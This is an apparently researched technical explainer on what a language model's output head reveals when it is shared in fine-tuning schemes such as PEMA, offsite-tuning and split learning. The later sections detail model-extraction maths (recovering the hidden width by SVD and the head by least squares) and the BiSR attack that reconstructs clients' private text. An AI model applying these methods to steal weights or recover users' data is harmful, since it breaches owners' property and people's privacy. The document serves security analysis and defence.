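# Sharing a language model's output head between a model owner and a data owner: what it reveals and how it can be protected

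## The output head, tied weights and the two owners

A language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The output head is the last matrix of weights in that calculation. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during a long and expensive training run, and companies with leading commercial models generally keep them secret. Their customers also have data they want to keep private. A hospital, for example, may want to fine-tune a model on its patient records, which means continuing the training so that the model does better on that kind of text. Ordinarily, either the company has to give the hospital the weights or the hospital has to give the company the records.

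Some fine-tuning schemes try to protect both the company's model and the customer's data. *PEMA* (Kim, Kim and Bak, 2023) proposes a scheme in which the company runs almost the whole model and the customer uses the intermediate results to train a small add-on. To do this, the customer needs the company's output head. How much the company reveals by sharing that matrix depends first on what the matrix does.

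### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary, whose length is v. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind describes a vocabulary of 262,000 entries in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), with a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits and preserves spaces.

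Suppose the text is "The train leaves at". The model uses the number of the last token, "at", to look up one row of the input embedding E, a table with v rows and d columns. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) describes this step as a single matrix lookup, and it involves no arithmetic. The row is a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden width.

The vector then passes through a series of transformer blocks, 26 in the smallest Ministral 3 model and 40 in the largest. Each block adds to the vector information from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, and the output of a small neural network that works on the vector alone. The vector's length stays d throughout. By the end, it represents everything in the sentence that bears on the next token, not just "at". A final normalization rescales the vector to give the hidden state h.

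Now the output head comes in. The head W has the same shape as E, v rows by d columns, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by h entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives that token's score, or logit. Written for all tokens at once, the logits are z = Wh. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_v))

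For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A sampling program picks a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and then the process repeats.

Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same three probabilities, because softmax responds only to differences. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, write out what follows for the head: anyone can subtract one and the same vector from every row of W, and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. This freedom, a common row offset, means that probabilities alone can never pin down W completely. (Gemma 4 is a partial exception, since it bends its logits through a curve that limits their size before softmax sees them, and there an offset does change the result unless someone corrects for it.)

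The head is a matrix with far more rows than columns. DeepSeek-V3's head has 129,280 rows and 7,168 columns, or about 18 rows per column. The ratio is about 70 to 1 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and over 100 to 1 in Gemma 3 4B. The v logits are computed from only d numbers, so they can vary in at most d independent ways, and the mathematics of extraction starts from this limit.

### One matrix for two jobs

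Weight tying uses a single matrix for both E and W, which is possible because they have the same shape and each holds one vector per token. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes a small tied model for the Luganda language. The model normalizes the output of its final block and multiplies it by the transposed input embedding to get the logits. With a vocabulary of 8,192 and a width of 256, tying saves 2,097,152 parameters, about a quarter of the model.

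A few earlier language models already shared the matrix, with little comment, and in 2016 two groups turned sharing into a deliberate technique. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, tried it on recurrent networks, the usual design of the time. On a standard corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, tying cut their large network from 66 million parameters to 51 million by removing one matrix of 10,000 words by 1,500 numbers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 78.4 to 74.3 on unseen text but rose from 37.8 to 48.5 on the training text, so the gain came from less overfitting. In translation, where they could share one matrix three ways, a model shrank from 168 million parameters to 80 million with no loss of quality.

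Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016) gave a theoretical argument for why tying should work in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*. They added a term to the training loss that rewards a network for giving some probability to words whose embeddings are close to the correct word's. They then considered an idealized case in which W and E have the same width, the training loss is zero, and a setting makes all the probabilities nearly equal. In that case the logits must satisfy Wh = Eu, where u is the embedding of the correct next word. The columns of W and E then span the same space, so W = EA for some d-by-d matrix A. The network can absorb A into its earlier computation, which allows W to be replaced by E.

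They checked this on a small network by measuring the distance between the two column spaces, from 0 (identical) to 1 (orthogonal). The distance was about 0.06 with the added term alone and almost 1 with the ordinary loss. If the same held in large models, I would give the second result more weight for a released head, because large models generally train on the ordinary loss, and nothing in that loss pushes an untied head toward the input embedding.

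Designers today seem to decide whether to tie embeddings mostly by model size. *Ministral 3* (2026) explains that the 3-billion-parameter model ties its embeddings so that they do not dominate the parameter count, while the 8- and 14-billion models keep separate input and output matrices. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows a similar cutoff, with tied embeddings at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings at 8, 14 and 32 billion.

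*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest survey, which examined the embedding tables of 291 downloadable model repositories and found 101 tied and 190 untied. The tied group includes GPT-2, Gemma 2 and 3, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Phi-4-mini. The untied group includes LLaMA-7B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2, GLM-5.3, gpt-oss and Olmo 3. Size does not strictly determine whether a model ties its matrices. IBM's Granite 3.3 ties them at 8 billion parameters, while Pythia, a family EleutherAI built for research, has separate matrices even at 14 million. The sample leans toward popular downloads and omits models with very large embedding files, so its tied share of about one third can't be generalized to all models.

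Quality is a weaker reason to choose either a tied or an untied head, because the reported differences are very small and in opposite directions. *onóna* (2026) reports that, at 142 million parameters, an untied head ended 0.009 nats worse than the tied baseline (a nat is a unit of prediction loss). In a 2020 experiment by Chung and colleagues on multilingual models, separate matrices raised an average benchmark score from 62.3 to 62.7.

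### Which job shapes a tied matrix

A data owner that receives the head of a tied model also receives the complete input embedding, since the two are the same matrix. It can then compute the vectors that enter the first block for any text. Whether the shared matrix is more like a typical input embedding or a typical output head is a separate question, because the two roles favor different weights.

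Press and Wolf inferred from the update rules that a tied matrix would resemble an untied model's output matrix, W, more than its input matrix, E. In an untied model, each training step changes only the rows of E whose tokens occur in the input, but it changes every row of W because softmax compares all tokens. In a tied model, the output layer's updates therefore change far more rows than the input layer's. They also compared the similarities between pairs of words in each matrix. The tied matrix correlated with the untied output matrix at 0.65 in their small network and 0.77 in the large one, and with the untied input matrix at 0.31 and 0.45.

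Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, repeated the comparison on transformers. Their best pair was the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers released both with the same core architecture. Nothing makes two separately trained models use the same coordinates, and comparing their token vectors directly gave cosine similarities near zero (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles). So the researchers fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other before measuring how well the rows matched.

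After that fit, the tied matrix had a mean cosine of 0.719 with the untied output head and 0.525 with the untied input embedding. A stricter fit, which allows only rotations, gave 0.669 and 0.420. Comparing each token's ten nearest neighbours requires no fit, and the tied matrix shared 73.3% of them with the output head and 49.6% with the input embedding. When the tied 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was compared with the untied 8-billion-parameter one, the figures were 71.0% and 36.6%. For GPT-Neo and Pythia they were much closer, at 40.8% and 37.2%, perhaps because those two models differ in more than whether their weights are tied.

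To find the cause, Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the gradient signal to the shared matrix came from the output side. They then multiplied the input side's gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, the matrix's similarity to the untied output head had dropped from 0.384 to 0.369, and its similarity to the input embedding had risen from 0.216 to 0.222. These changes are small and come from one run per setting, so I read them as support for the direction of the effect rather than its size. The two OLMo versions also trained on different editions of their dataset. Still, the older recurrent networks and three newer model families all show the same pattern, so it seems safe to treat a tied matrix as mainly an output head that also serves as an input table.

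*Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal in several untied models. Lopardo and colleagues find the same in the untied OLMo, where the mean cosine is 0.012 in raw coordinates, but a fitted linear map raises it to 0.574, so the two matrices do share structure. A data owner who has only W cannot use this map directly, because fitting it requires both matrices.

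### How much of the model the head is

The head has v times d parameters, so anyone with a model's published configuration can work out the head's share of the total. In OPT-1.3B, a Meta model that Kim and colleagues used in their experiments, the head has 50,272 rows and a width of 2,048. That makes 103 million parameters, or about 8% of the model's 1.3 billion. In LLaMA-7B, which they also used, the head has 32,000 rows and a width of 4,096, which makes 131 million parameters, or only about 2% of the model.

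The table compares these with other models, whose dimensions come mostly from Kadav and colleagues. The shares are based on the parameter count in each model's name, except for Pythia-70M, where they are based on actual counts, and DeepSeek-V3, where they are based on its total of 671 billion parameters.

| Model | Rows (v) | Width (d) | Parameters in the head | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
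| Pythia-70M, if tied | about 50,300 | 512 | 25.8 million | 58% |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 250,880 | 2,048 | 514 million | 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,208 | 2,560 | 671 million | 17% |
| Phi-4-mini | 200,064 | 3,072 | 615 million | 16% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 131,072 | 3,072 | 403 million | 13% |
| OPT-1.3B | 50,272 | 2,048 | 103 million | 8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 | 7,168 | 927 million | 0.14% |

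The first row is hypothetical, since Pythia does not tie its weights, but a tied model of that size would hand over more than half of its parameters with its head. In the Gemma 3 family, where vocabulary size is nearly constant, this fraction falls as the models get larger. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 302 million embedding parameters and 698 million others for the 1-billion model, so the embeddings make up 30% of the total. For the largest model, it lists 1,416 million and 25,600 million, which puts the embeddings at about 5%. The fraction falls because the head grows in proportion to the width, while the weights in each block grow roughly with the square of the width, and larger models usually have more blocks too.

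The head's share of a model's parameters measures how much of the model is disclosed, not how harmful the disclosure is. A small share can still matter, because DeepSeek-V3's head is a seventh of one percent of the model and has more parameters than many complete models. Even when the share is large, the recipient is not necessarily close to having a working copy, since the head cannot process a sentence without the blocks.

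### The model owner, the data owner and the adversary

The model owner is the company with the pretrained model, and the data owner is the party with the private text. In Kim and colleagues' arrangement, the model owner keeps E (unless it is tied to W) and the transformer blocks. The data owner keeps its target texts and its add-on. It sends prompts to the model owner and receives their hidden states and next-token probabilities. It also holds a copy of W so that it can turn its own adapted hidden states into probabilities. To know which token each row of W stands for, it needs the tokenizer, which some companies publish anyway.

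A model owner may want to protect several things, and exposing one does not necessarily expose the others. The head reveals the hidden width d, a clue to the model's size and design, because d is its number of columns. The owner may also want to protect the weights themselves, both in the head and in the rest of the model. It may want to hide what text it trained on, or the model's origin, for instance that it began as a copy of someone else's open model. It may also want to protect the model's behaviour, since a competitor who can imitate what the model does may not care about the exact weights. Whether an owner should worry about a leaked head depends largely on which of these it wants to protect.

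The adversary is the data owner, which is what cryptographers call honest but curious. It follows the protocol, sending the prompts its fine-tuning task calls for, running the agreed software and not breaking into the model owner's servers. But it stores everything it receives, compares it with every public model it can download, and can spend as long as it likes on the analysis. It may also know a lot about how companies build language models.

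A real customer might do more than this assumption allows, such as sending prompts designed to extract information or passing the head on to somebody else. A model owner who is safe against the curious customer may therefore not be safe against a dishonest one. However, a dishonest customer can learn anything the curious customer can learn from the head, the hidden states, the probabilities and the tokenizer.

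## Fine-tuning schemes that hand the head to the data owner

PEMA (Plug-in External Memory Adaptation) gives the data owner only the model's output head. Other schemes send whole transformer blocks, and most of them also send the head. Kim and colleagues tested PEMA on translating English into German and on rewriting informal English as formal English.

### How PEMA works

In the translation task, the data owner has English sentences and their German translations. It sends the model owner a prompt containing an instruction and one English sentence. The model owner runs the model and returns the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the model's predicted next token. That token is added to the prompt and the step repeats, giving one hidden state for each position in the translation. The data owner pairs each hidden state with the token at the same position in its own German sentence.

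The German sentences stay with the data owner because the model extends the prompt with its own predictions. However, once the model's translation departs from the reference, the stored token comes from a different sentence than the one the hidden state represents.

These pairs are the "external memory" in the scheme's name. For OPT-1.3B, a million pairs take about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Once the data owner has stored them, it can train its add-on without contacting the model owner again.

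The add-on consists of three small matrices. A compresses the hidden state from d numbers to r, where r is smaller than d. B expands the result to d numbers for prediction, and R expands it to d numbers for reconstruction:

h_rec = R A h

h_pred = B A h

p_PEMA = softmax(W h_pred)

The last line uses the model owner's head, which stays fixed. The training signal must pass back through W to reach B and A, so the data owner needs the actual values in W.

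Training has two stages. First the data owner trains the add-on to reproduce the stored hidden states, by minimizing the squared difference between h_rec and h. It then restarts A from random values, keeps the R it has trained, and minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = κ L_rec + (1 − κ) L_pred

L_rec is the same squared difference. L_pred is the cross-entropy, which is large when the add-on gives the target token a low probability. The weight κ controls how strongly the add-on preserves what the original model encoded.

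To translate a new sentence, the data owner drops R and sends a prompt as before. The model owner returns h and the model's own next-token probabilities, p_LM, and the data owner mixes the two distributions:

p = λ p_PEMA + (1 − λ) p_LM

The add-on's share, λ, shrinks as the sentence grows, so the add-on mostly affects the opening. λ is the square of a counter that falls in equal steps from a chosen maximum to zero, over as many tokens as the source sentence has. With a maximum of 0.7, the share starts at 0.49, is about 0.12 halfway through and ends at zero, leaving only the original model to determine the output.

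The add-on has no nonlinear step, so W B A is another matrix with v rows and d columns. PEMA in effect trains a second output head whose columns must be linear combinations of W's columns. The data owner could also compute p_LM itself as softmax(Wh), so the probabilities add no information beyond h and W.

### Results and limitations

Kim and colleagues compared PEMA with several alternatives, including LoRA and offsite-tuning. LoRA trains small low-rank matrices alongside a model's existing weights, and offsite-tuning is an earlier two-owner scheme from Xiao, Lin and Han's *Offsite-Tuning* (2023). The table shows their results for OPT-1.3B. BLEU measures overlap with reference wording, COMET is a neural translation score that correlates with human judgment, and the formality score measures how much more formal the rewritten sentence is. Higher is better for all three. The style columns cover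 sentences about family and relationships.

| Method | Training memory (MB) | Translation, BLEU | Translation, COMET | Style, BLEU | Style, formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 9.55 | 57.24 | 55.00 | 11.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 20,082 | 10.15 | 61.44 | 29.17 | 52.28 |
| LoRA | about 5,000 | 4.28 | 39.32 | 20.98 | 45.71 |
| Offsite-tuning | 5,267 | 7.65 | 52.85 | 59.01 | 24.82 |
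| PEMA | 478 | 12.87 | 64.16 | 64.82 | 41.90 |

PEMA's memory saving is large, partly because its training step leaves out the transformer blocks, which the model owner has already run to produce the hidden states. The head takes up about 393 of the remaining 478 MB, at four bytes per number.

The quality scores need more caution. The researchers applied LoRA only to the attention output in the last layer, and on translation it did worse than the model with no fine-tuning, so it is a weak baseline. PEMA's output was also less formal than that of LoRA or full fine-tuning, although it matched the wording of the references far better.

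PEMA improves some models much more than others. On LLaMA-7B, it raised translation BLEU from 2.78 to 14.50, while LoRA reached 11.46. On OPT-30B, which was already much better at the task, it raised BLEU only from 18.22 to 19.22. The comparison with offsite-tuning covers only the smallest model.

In an ablation on OPT-30B, the prediction matrices, which use the head, produced most of the gain in the style task. They alone raised BLEU from 60.41 to 70.00, and the shrinking λ and the reconstruction loss together added less than one point. In translation, the prediction matrices supplied about half of a small improvement.

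Kim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the head "poses challenges related to model privacy". They ran their experiments on open models, and they note that nobody can yet apply PEMA in full to proprietary models because the companies do not share their heads. They leave to future work a new head that the data owner would build using a shared tokenizer.

### Whether PEMA also hands over the input embedding

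LLaMA-7B has separate matrices for its input embeddings and output head, so PEMA discloses only the head. OPT-1.3B probably uses one matrix for both, based on its parameter counts. Its 24 blocks hold 1,208 million parameters, the number Xiao and colleagues give for full fine-tuning. Adding one matrix of 103 million parameters and a small table of position vectors brings the total to 1.32 billion, which rounds to the 1.3 billion in the model's name. With two matrices, the total would be 1.42 billion, which rounds to 1.4 billion.

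Kim and colleagues report that OPT-1.3B needs 5,021 MB of memory to run after full fine-tuning, which adds no parameters. At four bytes per parameter and 2^20 bytes per megabyte, a tied model, whose head and input embedding share weights, would need about 5,019 MB, and an untied one about 5,412 MB. The data owner in the OPT-1.3B experiments therefore very likely held the complete input embedding as well as the head.

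### Offsite-tuning and ScaleOT

In offsite-tuning, the model owner sends the data owner a smaller working model. The model owner keeps the first two and last two blocks intact and compresses the middle. In OPT-1.3B, it reduces the 20 middle blocks to eight, then trains those eight to imitate the output of the original 20. The data owner fine-tunes the four intact blocks on its private text, with the compressed middle standing in for the original. It returns the four blocks but none of the training text, and the model owner plugs the blocks into the full model.

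Xiao and colleagues judge the model owner's protection by whether the smaller model, after fine-tuning, performs worse than the full model with the returned blocks. The smaller model does perform worse. With OPT-1.3B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 15.54, compared with 13.15 for the full model (lower is better). But the original model scored 31.48 without fine-tuning, so the data owner ends up with a model that beats the original on the data owner's own kind of text.

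The gap also measures usefulness, not how many weights stay secret. For OPT-6.7B, the researchers lacked the computing power to retrain the middle, so they only dropped blocks from it. The data owner therefore holds exact copies of 22 of the model's 32 blocks. Xiao and colleagues say they have not ruled out leaks and call for research on whether a recipient could reconstruct the full model.

*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) chooses more carefully which blocks to share. It estimates each block's importance by repeatedly swapping blocks for small substitute networks and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen. The data owner fine-tunes the most important blocks. By default, the substitutes replace the least important quarter of all blocks, and the remaining blocks stay in place with simplified attention matrices.

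On eight question-answering tests with OPT-1.3B, the full model with the returned blocks averaged 49.9%, the same as full fine-tuning, against 49.0% for offsite-tuning. The data owner's smaller model averaged 46.2%, against 46.6% under offsite-tuning, so the gap between the two models, which protects the model owner, was slightly wider.

Both schemes must also give the data owner an input embedding and a head, because the smaller model reads text and computes a training loss on the data owner's machine. ScaleOT's parameter counts confirm this. For GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 blocks, Yao and colleagues list 1.27 billion parameters for the smaller model before they simplify the attention matrices. Its 36 remaining blocks account for about 1.11 billion. The difference matches two matrices of 50,257 rows and 1,600 columns, the size of GPT-2 XL's embedding and head. (GPT-2 ties its weights, so the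 count includes one matrix twice.)

Compared with these schemes, PEMA discloses few weights. For OPT-1.3B, it hands over only the head, which is 8% of the model. Offsite-tuning hands over the equivalent of 12 blocks plus the shared matrix, roughly 700 million parameters, more than half the size of the original. But eight of those blocks are altered copies, and offsite-tuning gives the data owner no hidden states from the full model during training.

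### Split learning with the head on the client's side

Split learning cuts a model into consecutive parts and runs them on different machines. The data owner, or client, passes its text through the first part and sends the resulting vectors to the model owner's server, which runs the next part. During training, the gradients travel back along the same route.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe two main ways to split the model. In a two-part split, the client holds only the first layers and sends the correct answers to the server, which computes the loss. In a three-part or "U-shaped" split, the client holds both the first and last layers and computes the loss itself. The U-shaped split doubles the traffic between client and server, but the survey treats a local loss as essential for fine-tuning language models. The correct answers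 are the input text shifted by one token, so a server that receives them has the text.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, describe a way to split LLaMA2-7B between a client and a server. The client holds the input embedding, the first two and last two blocks, the final normalization and the output head. The server holds the 28 blocks in between. The client's part has about 1.1 billion parameters, or 16% of the model. Tying the input embedding to the output head makes no difference to this kind of disclosure, since the client receives both matrices anyway.

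*A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the head with the model owner when fine-tuning for classification tasks such as sentiment analysis. The model owner sends the client only the embedding layer, sometimes with the first few blocks, and runs the rest of the model. It returns the model's outputs to the client, which computes the loss and sends back the gradient.

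That exchange would not hide the correct tokens in next-token training. With the usual loss, the gradient for each token's logit is its predicted probability, minus one if the token is correct. Only the correct token has a negative entry, so the model owner could read the text from the gradients. If the model's embedding layer and head share weights, sending the embedding layer also reveals the head.

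The U-shaped split is common in current research. It appears in work by Chen and colleagues, in *DualGuard* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a defence for split fine-tuning, and in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Research designs cannot show how many companies use it with confidential models. All three groups experiment on openly downloadable models and treat the server as the adversary, so their work provides no evidence about what a curious client could learn from the layers it holds.

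Some versions also send the head to many data owners. Jin and colleagues simulate 64 clients that improve one model together. In each of 256 rounds, the server sends the current client-side layers, including the head, to eight clients and then averages the updates they return. A model owner using this scheme would have to trust every client with its head and would keep sending out newer versions of it.

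The table lists what each scheme gives the data owner during fine-tuning.

| Scheme | Blocks received | Output head | Input embedding | Results from the model owner's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMA, Kim and colleagues | None | Yes | Only if tied | Final hidden states and predicted tokens; next-token probabilities when in use |
| Offsite-tuning, Xiao and colleagues | First two, last two and a compressed middle | Yes, by inference | Yes, by inference | None |
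| ScaleOT, Yao and colleagues | The most important ones; others simplified or replaced | Yes, by parameter count | Yes, by parameter count | None |
| U-shaped split of LLaMA2-7B, Chen and colleagues | First two and last two | Yes | Yes | Hidden states from the 30th block, and gradients |
| Split-and-Privatize, Shen and colleagues | None, or the first few | Only if tied | Yes | Model outputs, and gradients if the client trains its part |

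In the U-shaped split, the client runs the last two blocks, so it also obtains the final hidden state h. It has everything a PEMA customer has, plus the embedding and four blocks.

### What the data owner risks in return

PEMA keeps the training targets private but not the source texts, which the model owner receives as readable prompts. Once the adapted model is in use, the data owner must also send back each token it chooses so the model owner can compute the next hidden state. The model owner therefore sees the output too, a problem Kim and colleagues acknowledge. This may be acceptable for translating product manuals, but it would fail to protect the patient records in a hospital's prompts.

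Split learning sends vectors instead of text, but the vectors can reveal nearly as much. Chen and colleagues built BiSR, an attack in which the model owner follows the protocol but tries to recover the client's text. The attack works because fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so the model owner's original copy of the client's layers remains close to the client's version. The model owner runs other text through its copy of the first layers and trains a small network to turn the resulting vectors back into words. It applies this network to the client's vectors to get a first draft of the private text, then adjusts the draft until the vectors and gradients it would produce match the ones the client sent.

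The researchers tested BiSR on LLaMA2-7B with six blocks at the start of the client's part. They scored the recovered text with ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences and gives 100% for a perfect match. Scores ranged from 92.6% on programming tasks to 99.6% on news articles with names and other sensitive details. The attacker's training text was altered news articles, so the score on programming tasks suggests that the attack does not need training text much like the client's.

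Jin and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. Without a defence, BiSR scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, across four Llama and Ministral models and three datasets. They also tried an attack that needs no training, in which the server applies its own copy of the last layers and the head to the vectors it has computed and reads off the predicted tokens. This attack scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on long mental-health conversations. Placing the head with the client therefore gives the client's text little protection if the model owner keeps a copy of it.

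Both recent defences exploit the attacker's reliance on the original weights. *DualGuard* moves the client's first and last layers away from their original values before joint training starts, and Liu and colleagues report that this cut the average reconstruction score from 0.752 to 0.167. Jin and colleagues leave those layers in place and add two small networks that stay on the client, one to disguise outgoing vectors and one to repair returning ones. BiSR's score then fell to 0.27 or less in every test. The repair is imperfect, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at sorting banking requests dropped from 70.9% to 66.4%.

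## What the mathematics says each disclosure reveals

A PEMA customer receives W, so it does not need to infer it. A more cautious model owner might keep W and share only the hidden states, only the probabilities, or access to a server that applies W on request. The equation z = Wh connects all of these, so a data owner who sees two of its terms can often solve for the third.

Softmax complicates this slightly because it replaces each logit with a log-probability, log p_i = z_i − c. The constant c varies between outputs but is the same for every token within an output, so centring the log-probabilities, by subtracting the average of all v entries, removes it. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give log-probabilities of about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and centring turns both lists into 1, 0 and −1. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025)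 uses the same step to treat log-probabilities as centred logits. Centring the head means subtracting the average row of W from every row. Because this shifts every row by the same vector, the centred head gives the same probabilities as W.

### Log-probabilities alone

Suppose the data owner sees all v log-probabilities for many prompts but no hidden states. Each centred output is a weighted sum of the d columns of the centred head, so the outputs, like the logits, span at most d dimensions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove this for logits and for probabilities in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They also point out that any d independent outputs form a basis, so every other output is a linear combination of them. Godey and Artzi (2026) show in *Lost in Backpropagation* that log-probabilities can span one more dimension without centring, because each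 output is the logits minus its own multiple of the all-ones vector.

To find d, the data owner puts n outputs, with n larger than d, side by side as the columns of a v × n matrix Q. It computes the singular values of Q, which measure how far the columns spread along a set of perpendicular directions. In exact arithmetic, d of them would be positive and the rest zero. Rounding makes the rest tiny instead, so the data owner takes d to be the number of values before the sharpest drop. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in a toy model of width 64, the singular values fall by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th.

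This works only if the hidden states span all d dimensions. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but at ordinary precision its hidden states span only 757 dimensions, so the method returns 757. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) traced the mismatch to about a dozen directions in which the hidden states barely vary.

The same calculation gives most of W. The singular value decomposition writes Q as UΣVᵀ, and the first d columns of UΣ equal the centred head multiplied by some unknown invertible d-by-d matrix G. The outputs do not determine G, because a head WG applied to hidden states G⁻¹h produces exactly the same logits as W applied to h. So log-probabilities alone determine the head except for G and the row offset. For LLaMA-7B, G has 4,096² entries, or about 16.8 million, which is 12.8% of the head's 131 million.

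Log-probabilities also determine the hidden states up to a linear map. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that d + 1 log-probabilities are enough for this, and uses the result to reconstruct hidden prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the low-rank description from single next tokens to whole continuations.

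The final normalization narrows the uncertainty about G. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that every normalized vector has length √d. The vectors then lie on a sphere, and a linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. The data owner first writes each output as d coordinates x = Uᵀz, with z centred. It then looks for the matrix A that satisfies xᵀAx = 1 for all of them. Factoring A as MᵀM gives

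W = U M⁻¹ O

where O is an unknown rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A rotation has d(d − 1)/2 free numbers, which is 8.4 million for LLaMA-7B, half as many as before.

This step needs far more data and computation than the first. Determining an ellipsoid in d dimensions takes d(d + 3)/2 outputs, or 8,394,752 for a model with a width of 4,096. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recovered the ellipsoid of a one-million-parameter model with a width of 64. From timings at widths up to 256, they estimated that recovering the ellipsoid of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, although they call the extrapolation rough. They also leave open whether a faster algorithm exists, so recovery at that size has not been proved impractical.

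The rotation is a firmer limit. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so RMSNorm gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it. *ARO* (2026) explains that a whole transformer computes the same function if every matrix that reads from or writes to the vector passing between the blocks is rotated. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for this reason, W cannot be recovered exactly from outputs. Their proof also covers LayerNorm, an older normalization that subtracts the average entry first.

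Noise affects the recovered width less than the recovered head. Khilar added random noise to the toy model's logits, whose typical size was 1. The width came out as 64 at every noise level, from a standard deviation of 0.0001 up to 1. At the highest level, the 64th singular value was still 2.56 times the 65th. The error in the recovered head was about 0.036 times the noise level. An owner who adds noise to the logits may therefore make the recovered weights less accurate but still reveal the width. The test covers one small model with simple, independent noise.

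### Hidden states with log-probabilities

A PEMA customer using its finished add-on receives both h and the model's next-token probabilities. With n hidden states as the columns of a matrix H, and the matching centred log-probabilities as the columns of Z, the equation is

Z = W_c H

where W_c is the centred head. The only unknown is W_c. If d of the hidden states are linearly independent, the data owner can use just those and compute W_c = ZH⁻¹. With more than d, it uses least squares, which picks the matrix with the smallest total squared mismatch and averages out rounding errors.

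A head with four tokens and a width of 2 is small enough to solve by hand. Its rows are (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,0), and the data owner has seen the hidden states (1,0) and (0,1). For h = (1,0), the logits are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The constant c is log(2e + 2), or about 2.006, so the log-probabilities are −1.006, −2.006, −1.006 and −2.006. Their average is −1.506, and subtracting it leaves 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The table gives the calculations for both hidden states.

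| Token | True row of W | Log-probability for h = (1,0) | Centred | Log-probability for h = (0,1) | Centred | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −1.006 | 0.5 | −2.006 | −0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | −2.006 | −0.5 | −1.006 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| C | (1, 1) | −1.006 | 0.5 | −1.006 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| D | (0, 0) | −2.006 | −0.5 | −2.006 | −0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) |

Every recovered row is the true row minus (0.5, 0.5), which is the average row of W.

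These hidden states are convenient because each one picks out a single column, but others work too. For h = (1,1), the centred outputs are 0, 0, 1 and −1, and for h = (1,−1) they are 1, −1, 0 and 0. Half their sum is 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which is the first column as before, and half their difference is the second. The data owner can recover the columns without choosing the hidden states, as long as it knows them. If it didn't, it couldn't tell which pair of hidden states had produced the two lists of outputs.

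Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, worked out this method for text classifiers that put a private last layer on top of a public model. They subtract the log-probability of one reference class instead of the average, which sets that class's row to zero. With token A as the reference, the example's rows would be (0,0), (−1,1), (0,1) and (−1,0), which is another version of the same head. When the public part was unchanged, the attacker knew the hidden states exactly, as a PEMA customer does, and the copied classifiers agreed with the originals on every test input. The attack needed at most twice as many queries as the model's width. Agreement fell when the owner had also fine-tuned the public part, because the attacker then had only approximate hidden states.

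For OPT-1.3B, about 2,048 positions in generated text would be enough to recover the head, provided their hidden states are linearly independent. That is about 70 translated sentences at 30 tokens each. The recovered head would be sufficient for PEMA. It gives the right probabilities and, because a row offset cancels out of the gradient, the right training signal. Withholding the head therefore protects very little if the model owner sends hidden states and full probabilities.

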